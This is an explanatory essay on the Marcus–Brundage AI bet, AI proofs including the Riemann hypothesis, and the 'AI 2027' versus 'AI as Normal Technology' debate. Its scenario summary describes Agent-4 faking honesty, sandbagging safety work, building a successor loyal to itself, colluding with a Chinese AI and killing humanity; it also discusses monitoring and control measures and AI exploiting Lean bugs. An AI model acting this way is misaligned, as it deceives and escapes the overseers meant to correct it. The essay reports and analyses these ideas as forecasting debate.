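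Claude has meanwhile written far longer programs of a special kind. Its proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17.4 million lines long in the language of the proof checker Lean. But Claude worked on it with a professional mathematician, whereas the task in the bet calls for working from a plain-language description or with a non-expert. A theorem can also be stated exactly in a few lines, while a customer who asks for a booking system rarely knows exactly what it should do, and Lean can't detect that a program is the wrong one for the customer.

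### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

Five weeks after Marcus wrote "approximately zero", OpenAI released 372 new mathematical results from an unreleased model. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) called October 6 one of the biggest days in the history of mathematics. The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even slightly better approximations than today's best are infeasible to compute for many optimisation problems. Others included ways to multiply integers and compute the Fourier transform in slightly fewer than n log n steps, a barrier that had stood since the 1960s.

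Lean had certified some of the proofs, including the one for Unique Games, but almost nobody understood any of them yet. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She found that the paper cited irrelevant work, borrowed results without explanation, and was impossible to read without AI help. She also found that the proof relied on a "completely new bizarre code", unlike the ones specialists had been using.

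Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, objected that OpenAI had explained almost nothing. The company had not disclosed how the model worked or was trained, whether it revised its proofs after Lean rejected them, or how often it failed. Marcus concluded that the system could be a real step towards AGI, or just a clever use of Lean, "with no generality whatsoever", in a field where computers can check answers.

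He was right that outsiders couldn't tell which. The missing failure rate matters a lot for most of the ten tasks, which require reliability, but much less for scientific discovery. Scientists fail at most of the hard problems they try, and one who solves a great problem after failing at ninety-nine has still made a great discovery.

However, a high failure rate could mean that AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it. The Riemann hypothesis was a good test of this because people had named it as a milestone long before. It concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If each whole number x independently had a 1/ln x chance of being prime, the count of primes up to n would typically differ from its expected value by around √n. The hypothesis implies that the real count differs by little more than that.

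An AI had proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis in October, and on November 20 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis and a more general form of it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that volunteers from the Lean community verified the proof, and quotes Alpöge's letter about how he and Claude did it.

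Alpöge had noticed that two ideas, one of them new, worked together in a simplified setting. He looked for a setting in the real problem where they might work in the same way, and guided Claude to it. Mathematicians had long known how to prove a version of the hypothesis for a simpler number system by counting some solutions several times. There is no obvious way to do this with the ordinary integers. Claude and Alpöge replaced the repeated counting with a long chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed the chain's length, which Alpöge expected would astonish other mathematicians. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

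Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026). He compared it to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which was won by brute force and hardly carried over to anything else. The proof was 250,000 pages long and, as far as he had heard, introduced no new techniques or concepts. He also said he had predicted in 2024 that checkable methods would help mathematics more than other fields.

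Marcus's point about concepts looks premature. In his letter, Alpöge described an approach he considered new, including a surprising suggestion from Claude, and he expected others to shorten the proof greatly. Deep Blue is also a poor comparison for the method, since it won by searching through huge numbers of positions, whereas Claude worked out an argument that draws on a large part of number theory. Marcus has a stronger case about where else the method will work, because Lean can reject a false step in a proof and no program can do the same for a dull scene in a screenplay.

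Yudkowsky drew a much more alarming conclusion from nearly the same premise. In remarks that Mowshowitz quoted, Yudkowsky expected the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he thought included AI research. He and Marcus therefore agree that checking made the result possible, but they disagree about how much of the world can be checked and whether an AI that improves other AIs would then learn the rest.

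### Would a judge call it a Nobel-caliber discovery?

For task 9 the AI must make its discovery "with little or no human involvement". The Riemann proof probably fails this condition, because Alpöge chose the direction, supplied the opening ideas and found the setting where they worked. His timeline runs about six weeks, from October 6 to November 16, which is less than the ten person-weeks that the cost rule allows. But that rule makes more sense as an allowance for setting up the system and checking its work than for contributing the key idea.

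OpenAI's October results may be better candidates. The company reported using the same procedure across them, which suggests that no mathematician guided each proof as Alpöge had, but it has not described the procedure. The judges would therefore have one well-documented discovery that involved too much human help, and several others for which they can't tell how much help people gave. Publishing OpenAI's records might alone bring Brundage much closer to passing the task. More generally, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) concluded in late November that people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies.

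"Paradigm-shifting" is a separate requirement. A discovery shifts a paradigm if it changes how people in a field think and work, and proving what everyone already believed may not do that. Few experts doubted the Riemann hypothesis. Another October result shows that randomness gives no extra power to programs with very little memory, and Aaronson wrote that its truth "was never in serious doubt". But when OpenAI's model answered a question about quantum computers that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007, it proved the opposite of what most experts had expected.

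The proofs could still change mathematics through their methods. But Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, thought mathematicians would probably need years to explain the ideas and reconstruct them for themselves. The bet's deadline is in 2027 and its judges may take months, so an AI could make a paradigm-shifting discovery in time without anyone being able to recognise it as one before the bet is decided.

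There is also no Nobel Prize in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis surely qualifies if "Nobel-caliber" just means "as important as work that wins the prize", but a strict judge might ask for physics, chemistry or medicine. VentureBeat lists two November results in physics: a candidate framework for combining gravity with quantum mechanics, and a proposed new definition of the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles. Either would answer this objection if it holds up, but a theory of quantum gravity is extremely hard to test by experiment, and Lean can only check its mathematics.

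A generous panel might judge that AI has now completed task 9, if it counted the October results as science and assumed that humans had helped little. By the ordinary meaning of the task's wording, AI has not yet clearly done it, though it has come much closer than Marcus's count suggested in September.

### Twenty papers out of twenty

Task 10 was the task most affected by the events of 2026. Mathematicians write proofs for each other and leave out steps that an expert can fill in. Formalising a proof means writing out every step in a language such as Lean so that a program can check it. Christian Szegedy, a co-founder of xAI, argued in 2019 that automating this would lead to superhuman AI mathematicians, and set 2029 as his target. In 2024 he changed the target to 2026, and Marcus replied that he was less optimistic, according to *数学要“毕业”了，xAI联创宣判* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet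 新智元. For a possible bet, Szegedy proposed the claim that such a mathematician would exist before June 2026. If the Riemann proof is the standard, his date was wrong by less than six months.

The bet at first required AI to formalise "arbitrary" proofs. Litt objected that a new paper may depend on older papers that nobody has formalised, which depend on others in turn, so an AI might have to formalise a large body of earlier work to check one theorem. After Litt discussed the problem with Davis, who had designed the original challenge, Marcus and Brundage limited the bet to papers whose sources are already in formal libraries, or can be traced back to them by reading at most N further pages. In June 2026 they had still not chosen N. The AI must succeed on 20 such papers from different areas.

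That is a high standard, because a system that formalises 90% of papers correctly has a 12% chance of getting 20 in a row (0.9^20). To have an even chance, it must succeed on about 97% of papers. But Lean makes the standard easier to meet, because when Lean rejects an attempt, the system can try again until it has spent the $1 million.

Some errors would get past Lean. It checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper. An AI that leaves out a condition or misreads a definition may produce a valid proof of a different statement. Someone who knows the field has to compare the two statements, though this takes far less time than checking the whole proof. Lean has also had bugs, some of which allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and Aaronson warned that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such flaws.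 He saw no sign that Claude had done so. By November 20, several AI results had needed retractions, but none of those had a Lean certificate.

The Riemann proof shows that AI can formalise mathematics on an enormous scale. It doesn't quite show that AI can pass task 10, because Claude was formalising an argument it had helped to create and could choose steps that were easy to express in Lean. Another mathematician's paper may contain gaps, pictures or small mistakes, and the AI has to work out what the author meant. OpenAI's release leaves the same doubt, since some of its 372 results came without a certificate. The company may have been unable to formalise them or may not have tried.

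Even so, Brundage is probably closest to winning this task. In January 2025 Metaculus forecasters gave a 90% chance that AI would formalise arbitrary proofs before 2030, and the bet's amended version is easier than that. It is also easier to settle than the other tasks. Davis and Litt could pick 20 papers, and any company with a strong model could try them within weeks. Litt has conceded his own bet against AI mathematics, so he would be a credible judge if Marcus and Brundage both accepted him.

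### The odds with a year to go

In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning the bet and Brundage 17%. If they were right, Brundage's expected loss was about $16,300 (0.83 × $20,000 − 0.17 × $2,000), counting money as lost when it leaves his own charity. Those figures are nearly two years old, and forecasters have since badly underestimated AI in mathematics. A week before Alpöge's announcement, the Metaculus forecast for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 2035, down from the 2040s in July. Mowshowitz pointed out that many forecasters don't keep their numbers up to date, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than the forecast showed.

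Brundage seems not to have published a new estimate of his chances in 2026, but the "AI 2027" group has published a forecast for the same deadline. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35% to 65% chance, depending on the forecaster, that AI will match or exceed the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. All ten of the bet's tasks are cognitive, so Brundage should win easily if such an AI arrives and the judges can see that it has.

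Brundage could also win without such an AI, so 35% to 65% is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of his chances. But 65% is still well short of the 91% he needs to break even at ten to one. To take his side at those odds, even the most confident of these forecasters would have to think that he wins in about three quarters of the cases where such an AI doesn't arrive ((0.91 − 0.65)/0.35). The forecasters also assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much.

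In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thought they had raised their estimates too quickly. Their new evidence was about how fast AI speeds up AI research, and he saw nothing in it to show that an AI that excels at AI research would soon excel at everything else. He found it plausible that progress in other fields depends on data that is slow to collect, or on tasks where success is hard to define, but he had not studied this enough to take a firm position.

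Books and screenplays are hard to grade automatically, so a company can't train a model on millions of verdicts about whether a novel deserves a Pulitzer, as it can with proofs. If AI fails at both by the end of 2027, Brundage will have used up the two failures he is allowed. To win, he will then need AI to make a Nobel-caliber discovery with hardly any human help, formalise 20 papers out of 20, and pass all six tasks in which an invented fact or a single bug can count as failure.

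## "AI 2027" against "AI as Normal Technology": the arguments of 2025

Marcus and Brundage are betting on which tasks AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. Two long documents from April 2025 give different accounts of what would follow if it could do nearly all of them. "AI 2027" is a scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027 and, in one of two endings, kills everyone in 2030. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did and to take decades to have its full effect. Much of the public debate came to center on these two documents. Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology* names the journalist Ezra Klein among those who presented them as opposing views.

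### The scenario in "AI 2027"

Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote the scenario with Thomas Larsen, who had founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student. Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more readable. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The scenario centers on OpenBrain, a fictional company that stands for whichever AI developer is in the lead.

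OpenBrain concentrates on AI that is good at AI research. The plot therefore depends on AI R&D uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up AI research. An uplift of 1.5 means the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would have in a week and a half without AI.

| Date in the scenario | Model | What it can do | Uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Solves well-specified coding problems fast, but needs careful management | 1.5 |
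| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Nearly matches the best human research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Codes better than any human, in 200,000 copies | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, further trained | Does most of the research, with a few people still adding ideas | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Does AI research better than any human | 50 |
| December 2027 | Agent-5 | Far exceeds the best humans at every cognitive task | None given |

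These figures apply only to algorithms. The team attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate. An uplift of 10 therefore makes overall progress about five times faster.

Agent-3 depends on two breakthroughs. The first lets the model reason in long lists of numbers instead of words. These lists can carry over a thousand times more information, but people can't read them. The second is a training loop in which OpenBrain gets better answers from a model by letting it think for a long time or running many copies of it, then trains a new model to produce those answers quickly, and repeats the process.

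The same training gives the models goals that nobody intended. OpenBrain rewards success at hard tasks and can check honesty only in narrow areas, so Agent-4 learns to look honest. It secretly plans to make its successor loyal to itself instead of to the company. Researchers become suspicious when they find that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on safety, as if it had been using some of its intelligence to do that work badly. A whistleblower leaks their memo. By then China has stolen Agent-2, and its leading company is two months behind. A committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

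In the race ending of "AI 2027", the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4, and Agent-5 becomes the trusted adviser of most senior officials. China's AI also has its own goals. In 2029 the two AIs propose a peace treaty under which a jointly designed successor replaces them both. The successor serves the AIs rather than either country. In mid-2030 it finds people in the way of its factories and kills them with biological weapons and drones.

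In the slowdown ending of "AI 2027", the same committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Outside experts join the safety team, catch copies of Agent-4 contradicting each other, and shut it down. OpenBrain then builds models that reason in plain English. The first of them speeds up AI research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. Superintelligence still arrives in April 2028, only four months later than in the other ending, but it does what its makers intended. People survive and grow rich under the rule of whoever controls the AI, and "AI 2027" leaves open whether the committee ever gives up that power. "AI 2027" doesn't recommend this course, and calls the technical assumptions behind it optimistic.

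At publication, 2027 was the team's single most likely year for AGI, but they never claimed it was more likely than not, and their medians were somewhat later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that the dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. He also described a trade-off between detail and plausibility, since each added detail could turn out wrong. Critics soon attacked the model behind the dates, but most of the argument with Narayanan and Kapoor would be the same if every date were five years later.

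### The case for "normal technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They separate invention (new methods), innovation (products that use the methods) and diffusion (the spread of the products into use). In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption and adaptation, using software as an example. Language models are the invention, and an AI code editor is an innovation. Early adoption begins when individuals use the editor to make simple apps. Society adapts later, perhaps with software tailored to each user.

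The stages move at different speeds. Methods can improve quickly, but products take longer wherever mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars needed over two decades of similar trial and improvement because they can't learn by crashing repeatedly. Diffusion is the slowest stage because people have to change their habits, organisations have to change their structure, and legislators sometimes have to change the law.

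Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor had examined about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about people, such as who is likely to commit a crime. Most still relied on simple formulas that were decades old. More complex models can fail in ways that are hard to spot before they are used. The health software company Epic built a tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

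"AI as Normal Technology" also distinguishes capability, what a system can do, from power, its ability to change the world around it. It accepts that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. It proposes to keep capable AI from acquiring dangerous power by using ordinary engineering: audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs, and limiting access to what a task requires. It predicts that more and more human jobs will consist of this kind of control. By contrast, people who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a very capable AI will gain power whatever anyone does, so they put their hopes in alignment, which means giving the AI the right goals.

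Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, which means building defences that limit the damage whatever goes wrong. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, so they would rely more on email filters and staff training than on the model's refusal. They reject nonproliferation, or restricting who may have powerful models, because it concentrates power in a few companies.

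*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, objects to the title of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. It argues that AI as advanced as they allow for would start a debate about whether machines are conscious and deserve legal rights, and that such a debate would not be normal. In September 2025 they published a guide to the essay in their newsletter, which they had renamed AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They also rejected the label of skeptic, though they fit it in the sense of expecting AI's effects to come slowly.

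In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor warn against trying to settle the matter with benchmarks. Interest in their essay had surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people, and they found this strange. They had argued that AI's effects would be slow even if capabilities advanced rapidly, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough would show whether they were right. By that standard, Barnett's bet on seven milestones and Caplan's bet on his midterms were mostly about capabilities rather than effects.

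### Electricity, chatbots and the speed of adoption

The main precedent in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay is electrification. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. Factory owners gained much from it only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor saw signs of the same delay with AI. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. This use raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

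Those estimates imply that AI raised output by a quarter during the hours when people used it (0.125/0.5). If every worker used it all day with the same benefit, productivity would rise by 25%, about as much as eleven years of growth at 2% a year. This huge gain would happen only once. An assistant of that quality can't produce the explosive growth in "AI 2027", however fast it spreads. Explosive growth requires AI that does the work without people, and figures on how many people use assistants are little help in predicting when such AI will exist.

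In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the "AI 2027" team replied that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones set the pace of adoption. A survey had found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and AI use among legal professionals had risen from 19% to 79% in a year. A hospital has to buy a sepsis detector, install it and train people to use it, whereas a doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot. Alexander, a doctor himself, reported that he and many colleagues did so.

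This is a good answer to the argument from safety. A general chatbot can enter high-stakes work without any institution approving it, so the slow progress of specialised tools is a poor guide to how fast chatbots will be adopted. The reply is weaker against the argument from electricity, because a survey that counts doctors who have consulted a chatbot doesn't measure whether patients do better. In a footnote, the team cited a recent study which found that AI made programmers slower, and joked that useful AI would spread even faster. This weakens the reply further, because if programmers will adopt a tool that slows them down, adoption figures are weak evidence of its effects, as Narayanan and Kapoor had said.

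Ajeya Cotra, a senior adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described the disagreement better in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, her conversation with Narayanan in the magazine Asterisk. She thought Narayanan was asking when AI would have replaced the last job, which depends on the most conservative adopters. She was asking where the first explosive consequence might appear, and that could be among people such as criminals, who don't wait for regulators.

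The scenario requires only AI companies, governments and armed forces to adopt AI quickly. Electrification is strong evidence about how quickly factories and offices adopt technology, but weak evidence about these three groups, and Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their analysis because so much of it is secret. The AI Futures Project pointed out that the US Defense Department had just signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, more than a year earlier than in its scenario. But signing a contract is a much smaller step than putting an AI in charge of weapons, which the scenario's generals do within about a year of first hearing of Agent-5.

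In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like*, a scenario that made his name as a forecaster. The AI as Normal Technology guide calls its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but reports that its predictions about society were mostly wrong even in direction, which Kokotajlo conceded. That is a reason to take AI 2027's predictions about the models more seriously than its predictions about how presidents and voters will respond.

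### Whether AI can speed up its own research

Most barriers to diffusion disappear inside an AI company, where regulation is light and expert staff can use a new model on the day they finish training it. The AI Futures Project expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and considers this the main disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor hardly discussed self-improvement in their essay, but they argued in the guide that it wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and using powerful AI are largely outside the AI, where a better design can't remove them.

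The scenario does include bottlenecks. The 200,000 copies of Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 of the world's best coders, each sped up 30 times, and yet the uplift is only 4, partly because experiments need scarce chips. A simple formula shows how much the later figures demand. Suppose that AI can't speed up a share b of the time that research takes, and does the rest s times as fast. The whole then goes faster by a factor of

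1 / (b + (1 − b)/s)

which can never exceed 1/b. An uplift of 10 is possible only if b is below 10%, and an uplift of 50 only if b is below 2%. Waiting for experiments to run probably takes up more than 2% of research time at any AI company today. The scenario can get round this limit only if b shrinks as AI improves, for instance because an AI with excellent judgement needs far fewer experiments to learn the same thing. That is possible, but it is an assumption about judgement, and fast coding alone doesn't support it.

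Narayanan and Kapoor made two objections of their own that carry less weight. They suggested that AI researchers herd around popular ideas, which the AI Futures Project accepted as a risk in any field. They also expected automation to increase gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. The team agreed, because exponential growth is gradual too, but compared it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep for anyone to want to ski down.

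The two sides disagree about whether an AI that excels at AI research would soon excel at everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor think much of the necessary knowledge can be acquired only out in the world. Companies don't write down most of what their employees know, and testing a drug or an economic policy means trying it on people, with the risk of harm to society if it goes wrong. The AI 2027 team replied that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of occasional practice, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours. On this view, self-driving cars took decades because the software of the time needed far too much data, and better AI could need much less.

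One reader of the reply, who had taught adults to ride motorcycles, doubted that data efficiency was the whole explanation. Learners make counterintuitive movements correctly without being shown them, so the reader suggested that evolution might have already supplied the skill. A teenager has also spent sixteen years watching things move. But neither point shows that the speed limit holds, because an AI might also do most of its learning outside the car.

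Cotra and Narayanan agreed that this was the thing to test. Cotra imagined that 10 million practice runs on video games might cut the number of real examples needed to train an AI lawyer from 10 million to 10,000. Narayanan said that successful transfer of this kind would count strongly against him, and he was unusually specific about what else would:

- an agent reliable enough to plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell
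- a real-world skill, such as driving or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client, that developers had produced almost entirely in the lab
- a general assistant, by 2025 or 2026, that could send email and book flights well enough for him to want to use it
- evidence from inside AI companies that staff were letting AI lead teams and move significant sums of money

He doubted that any of this was close. He liked to play rock-paper-scissors with each new model, and he won every time because he let it go first. When he asked one model how he did it, it answered that he must be good at reading robot minds. Cotra thought such failures might come from one or two missing abilities, chiefly noticing one's own errors and learning from few examples. If so, AI could become more reliable in many fields at once after acquiring them.

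"AI 2027" has the better case on AI research, where experiments run on computers, errors do little harm and a program can often score the result. AlphaZero learned so fast under the same conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor have the better case on the step from AI research to every other kind of work, because nobody can learn in a week how a drug affects patients over five years. The scenario takes that step in about three months, between Agent-4 in September and full superintelligence in December. Tadepalli's doubts about the same group's forecasts in 2026 concerned this step.

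### The ceiling on forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that machines far outperform people at chess because chess rewards fast calculation, and that few real-world tasks do. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people already perform both tasks close to the limit set by randomness, which even an AI that learned with perfect efficiency could not exceed.

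The AI Futures Project saw no reason for the limit of forecasting ability to lie exactly at the current human level. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began to study forecasting formally around 1985 and found a small group of "superforecasters" who beat the previous best. Later, Metaculus did better than individuals by combining many forecasts. Before each of these advances, an observer could have mistaken the best forecasters of the day for the limit. The team also objected to the claim that intelligence is too ill-defined to compare across species. It cited a spoof paper that uses the same reasoning to prove that no machine, not even a jumbo jet, can be larger than a human, since "large" might refer to height, weight or volume.

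Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the AI as Normal Technology guide that Alexander had misread them and that they had never tied human ability to biology. In their view, better polls and tools raise human performance and will keep raising it, but they also help AI. They deny that sheer computation gives AI a decisive lead.

Some arithmetic makes it easier to see who is right about what. Forecasters often measure error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that an event has probability p, given everything the forecaster knows, and the forecaster says q. The average score is

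p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Skill can reduce only the (q − p)² term. If the true chance is 70%, the other term is 0.21, and a forecast of 60% adds only 0.01. Perfect judgement would improve the forecaster's score by less than 5%, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that there is little room left for improvement.

But p depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose more information would show the chance to be 95% in half of such cases and 45% in the other half. The average is still 70%, but the unavoidable error falls from 0.21 to about 0.15. So there may be plenty of room to improve on today's forecasters, more by finding information than by calculating as a chess computer does. An AI might gain an advantage by reading every local newspaper every morning, for example.

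Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a human team would have an AI do the reading. That reply exposes a gap in their prediction, which allows the people "simple automated tools" without defining "simple". If the tools include a language model as good as the one the people are competing against, the test measures only what people add to that model. In chess, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say, people add almost nothing. They admitted that the prediction needed to be made more precise, and nobody could bet on it in its current form.

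The prediction about persuasion is easier to accept, and it matters less to the scenario than it seems. Narayanan and Kapoor criticised an experiment in which an AI tried to talk people into giving a £20 bonus to charity, since people often give to charity anyway. Getting someone to do real harm to themselves is much harder. "AI 2027" expresses doubt that even a superintelligence could persuade a typical person to betray their country, and so leaves this out of the story. Agent-5 wins influence by ordinary lobbying and excellent advice, and "AI 2027" says the plot would work even if Agent-5 lobbied no better than a typical professional. The officials who hand over control believe that they are serving their own interests and their country's. Both predictions could come true without making that story much less likely.

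### Preparing for superintelligence or building resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor call an AI takeover a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements soon settled the question. They say the risk of nuclear war is different because no amount of observation will remove the uncertainty. They add that estimates of AI risk vary wildly and aren't based on similar past events or precise models, and that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of such estimates.

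The AI Futures Project replied that nuclear war has the same problem. The middle half of Metaculus forecasters' estimates of the probability of a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that AI will erode social trust, though there is no precise model of that either. The team recalled that in early March 2020 some people thought a global Covid pandemic was too speculative to worry about because it depended on unproven assumptions. It objected to treating great uncertainty about a danger as proof of safety.

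The reply is right about how to weigh a risk. If there is a 10% chance that AI takeover is a real danger, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if it is, the chance of catastrophe is 5%, and it deserves as much concern as a 5% chance of any equally bad outcome. But the distinction helps in deciding whether to wait. With seven years until the possible impact and telescopes available, it made sense to measure YR4 again before launching anything at it. Waiting is reasonable with AI too, if the evidence arrives while there is still time to act.

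Cotra and Narayanan spent much of their conversation on that condition. Narayanan expected clear warnings, partly because he thought progress would be continuous and partly because researchers could make it so by measuring the right things. Without that assumption, he said, the case for costly action had the same structure as the case for preparing for aliens who might land tomorrow. Cotra feared that companies would use AI almost entirely to make better AI, so the outside world would see little until very late.

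Cotra asked him to suppose that a randomised trial found AI could talk high school students through making smallpox. He said he would first tighten the screening of orders for the materials. When she asked what should happen to AI development in the meantime, he accepted that "some version of a pause" could be warranted if the evidence was compelling and if open models, which anyone can download and run, were not already as capable. Cotra immediately saw that the second condition might fail because nobody had restricted open models in time.

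Narayanan was not willing to restrict models in advance. He first wanted to know whether advice from a model was what bioterrorists lacked, and he thought governments would lose legitimacy by acting on unquantified risks. He also argued that restrictions make society fragile. In his view, people exposed to weak models build up defences as the models improve, rather like an immune system, whereas people protected by a restriction would be unprepared for the much stronger models they faced if it failed.

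His argument works well for fraud or hacking, where one person's AI defends against another's. It works less well if the AIs share goals that people don't. Cotra pointed out that misaligned systems might cooperate with each other against human control, and in "AI 2027" the American and Chinese AIs do this by making a treaty. The AI Futures Project accepts audits and monitoring for AI near the human level but doubts that they would hold against something much smarter. It borrows a computer security joke that a good password will stop most attackers but not Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Because security measures can fail against a capable enough opponent, intelligence agencies also worry about whether their own agents are loyal.

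In practice the two policies overlap a great deal. Both teams support transparency rules, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and international cooperation, and the AI Futures Project called Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies". According to a review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, Narayanan and Kapoor's message is that new safety laws against the catastrophic harms of AGI would be premature. That is a fair reading of their view on laws that limit who may build AI, but it leaves out the disclosure rules they want now.

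The people preparing for superintelligence have since made more specific proposals. Rodriguez and Cox describe "Plan A", an international agreement under which each country would regulate its own AI companies and could verify what the others were doing. About 99% of the computing power that matters for AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare to each other, and checks might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre. The plan has no single global regulator, which should ease some of Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about concentrated power. Its authors give it, or something like it, only a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

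### Looking for a middle ground

Many readers have tried to find a middle position between the two documents. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the AI as Normal Technology guide that this is surprisingly hard, because each document rests on a different account of how technology changes society, and a mixture may contradict itself. They expect that if they are wrong, they will be wrong about nearly everything. They declined to answer Alexander point by point because they felt he had mostly talked past them, and they preferred moderated conversations. They were also working with the "AI 2027" team on a joint statement, which appeared that November.

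Narayanan and Kapoor give an example of the two sides talking past each other. The "AI 2027" team kept asking them what the world would look like in 2027, and they answered that it would look much like 2025. Asked about 2035 or 2045, they refused to say, because they think some developments are too far off to foresee, just as nobody in the 1770s could have planned for electricity. The AI Futures Project guessed from that analogy that their timeline was 50 to 100 years.

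Narayanan and Kapoor are right that averaging the dates would miss the point. A forecast of superintelligence in 2050 would still leave open whether anything outside the AI could hold it back. But they offer another kind of middle ground in the same guide, where they write that their economic and safety arguments overlap very little and that a reader can consistently accept one without the other. Someone could believe that most firms will take decades to reorganise around AI, and also that an AI inside one company might escape control long before they finish.

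Cotra took a similar position in her conversation with Narayanan. If she is right, adoption surveys and productivity figures could look normal until shortly before a catastrophe, because the important changes would happen inside a few AI companies. She proposed that outsiders should be able to see how much those companies' own AI systems speed up their engineers and how many decisions staff leave to them. Narayanan strongly supported the idea and said that evidence of rapid, broad deference to AI would substantially change his views.

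## Criticism of the "AI 2027" timeline model and the authors' replies

The events of "AI 2027" speed up in March 2027, when OpenBrain's Agent-3 becomes a superhuman coder. Lifland and a co-author, Nikola Jurkovic, published a separate forecast, *Timelines Forecast* (2025), to explain why they found that date plausible, and included code that anyone could run. *Timelines Forecast* defines a superhuman coder as an AI that meets two conditions. A company must be able to run 30 times as many copies of it as the company has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power, and each copy must finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer.

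The forecast builds on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025.

The simpler of the forecast's two models extends the trend in AI time horizons until they are long enough for the job. METR had found that horizons doubled every 7 months between 2019 and 2025 but every 3.5 months from 2024 on, though the faster rate was based on few data points. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% range from 2.5 to 9.

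Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed about how long a horizon the trend had to reach. Lifland thought the real work of an AI company requires a horizon of about six months. METR's tasks are tidier than real work and need little knowledge of large codebases, so he required a horizon of ten years on them. Jurkovic required only a month and a half.

Each of them gave a 10% chance to a slowdown. They split the rest about evenly between a steady exponential and a "superexponential" curve, on which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The middle values of their estimates show how much depends on the shape of the curve, counting from March 2025 and taking a year as 2,000 working hours:

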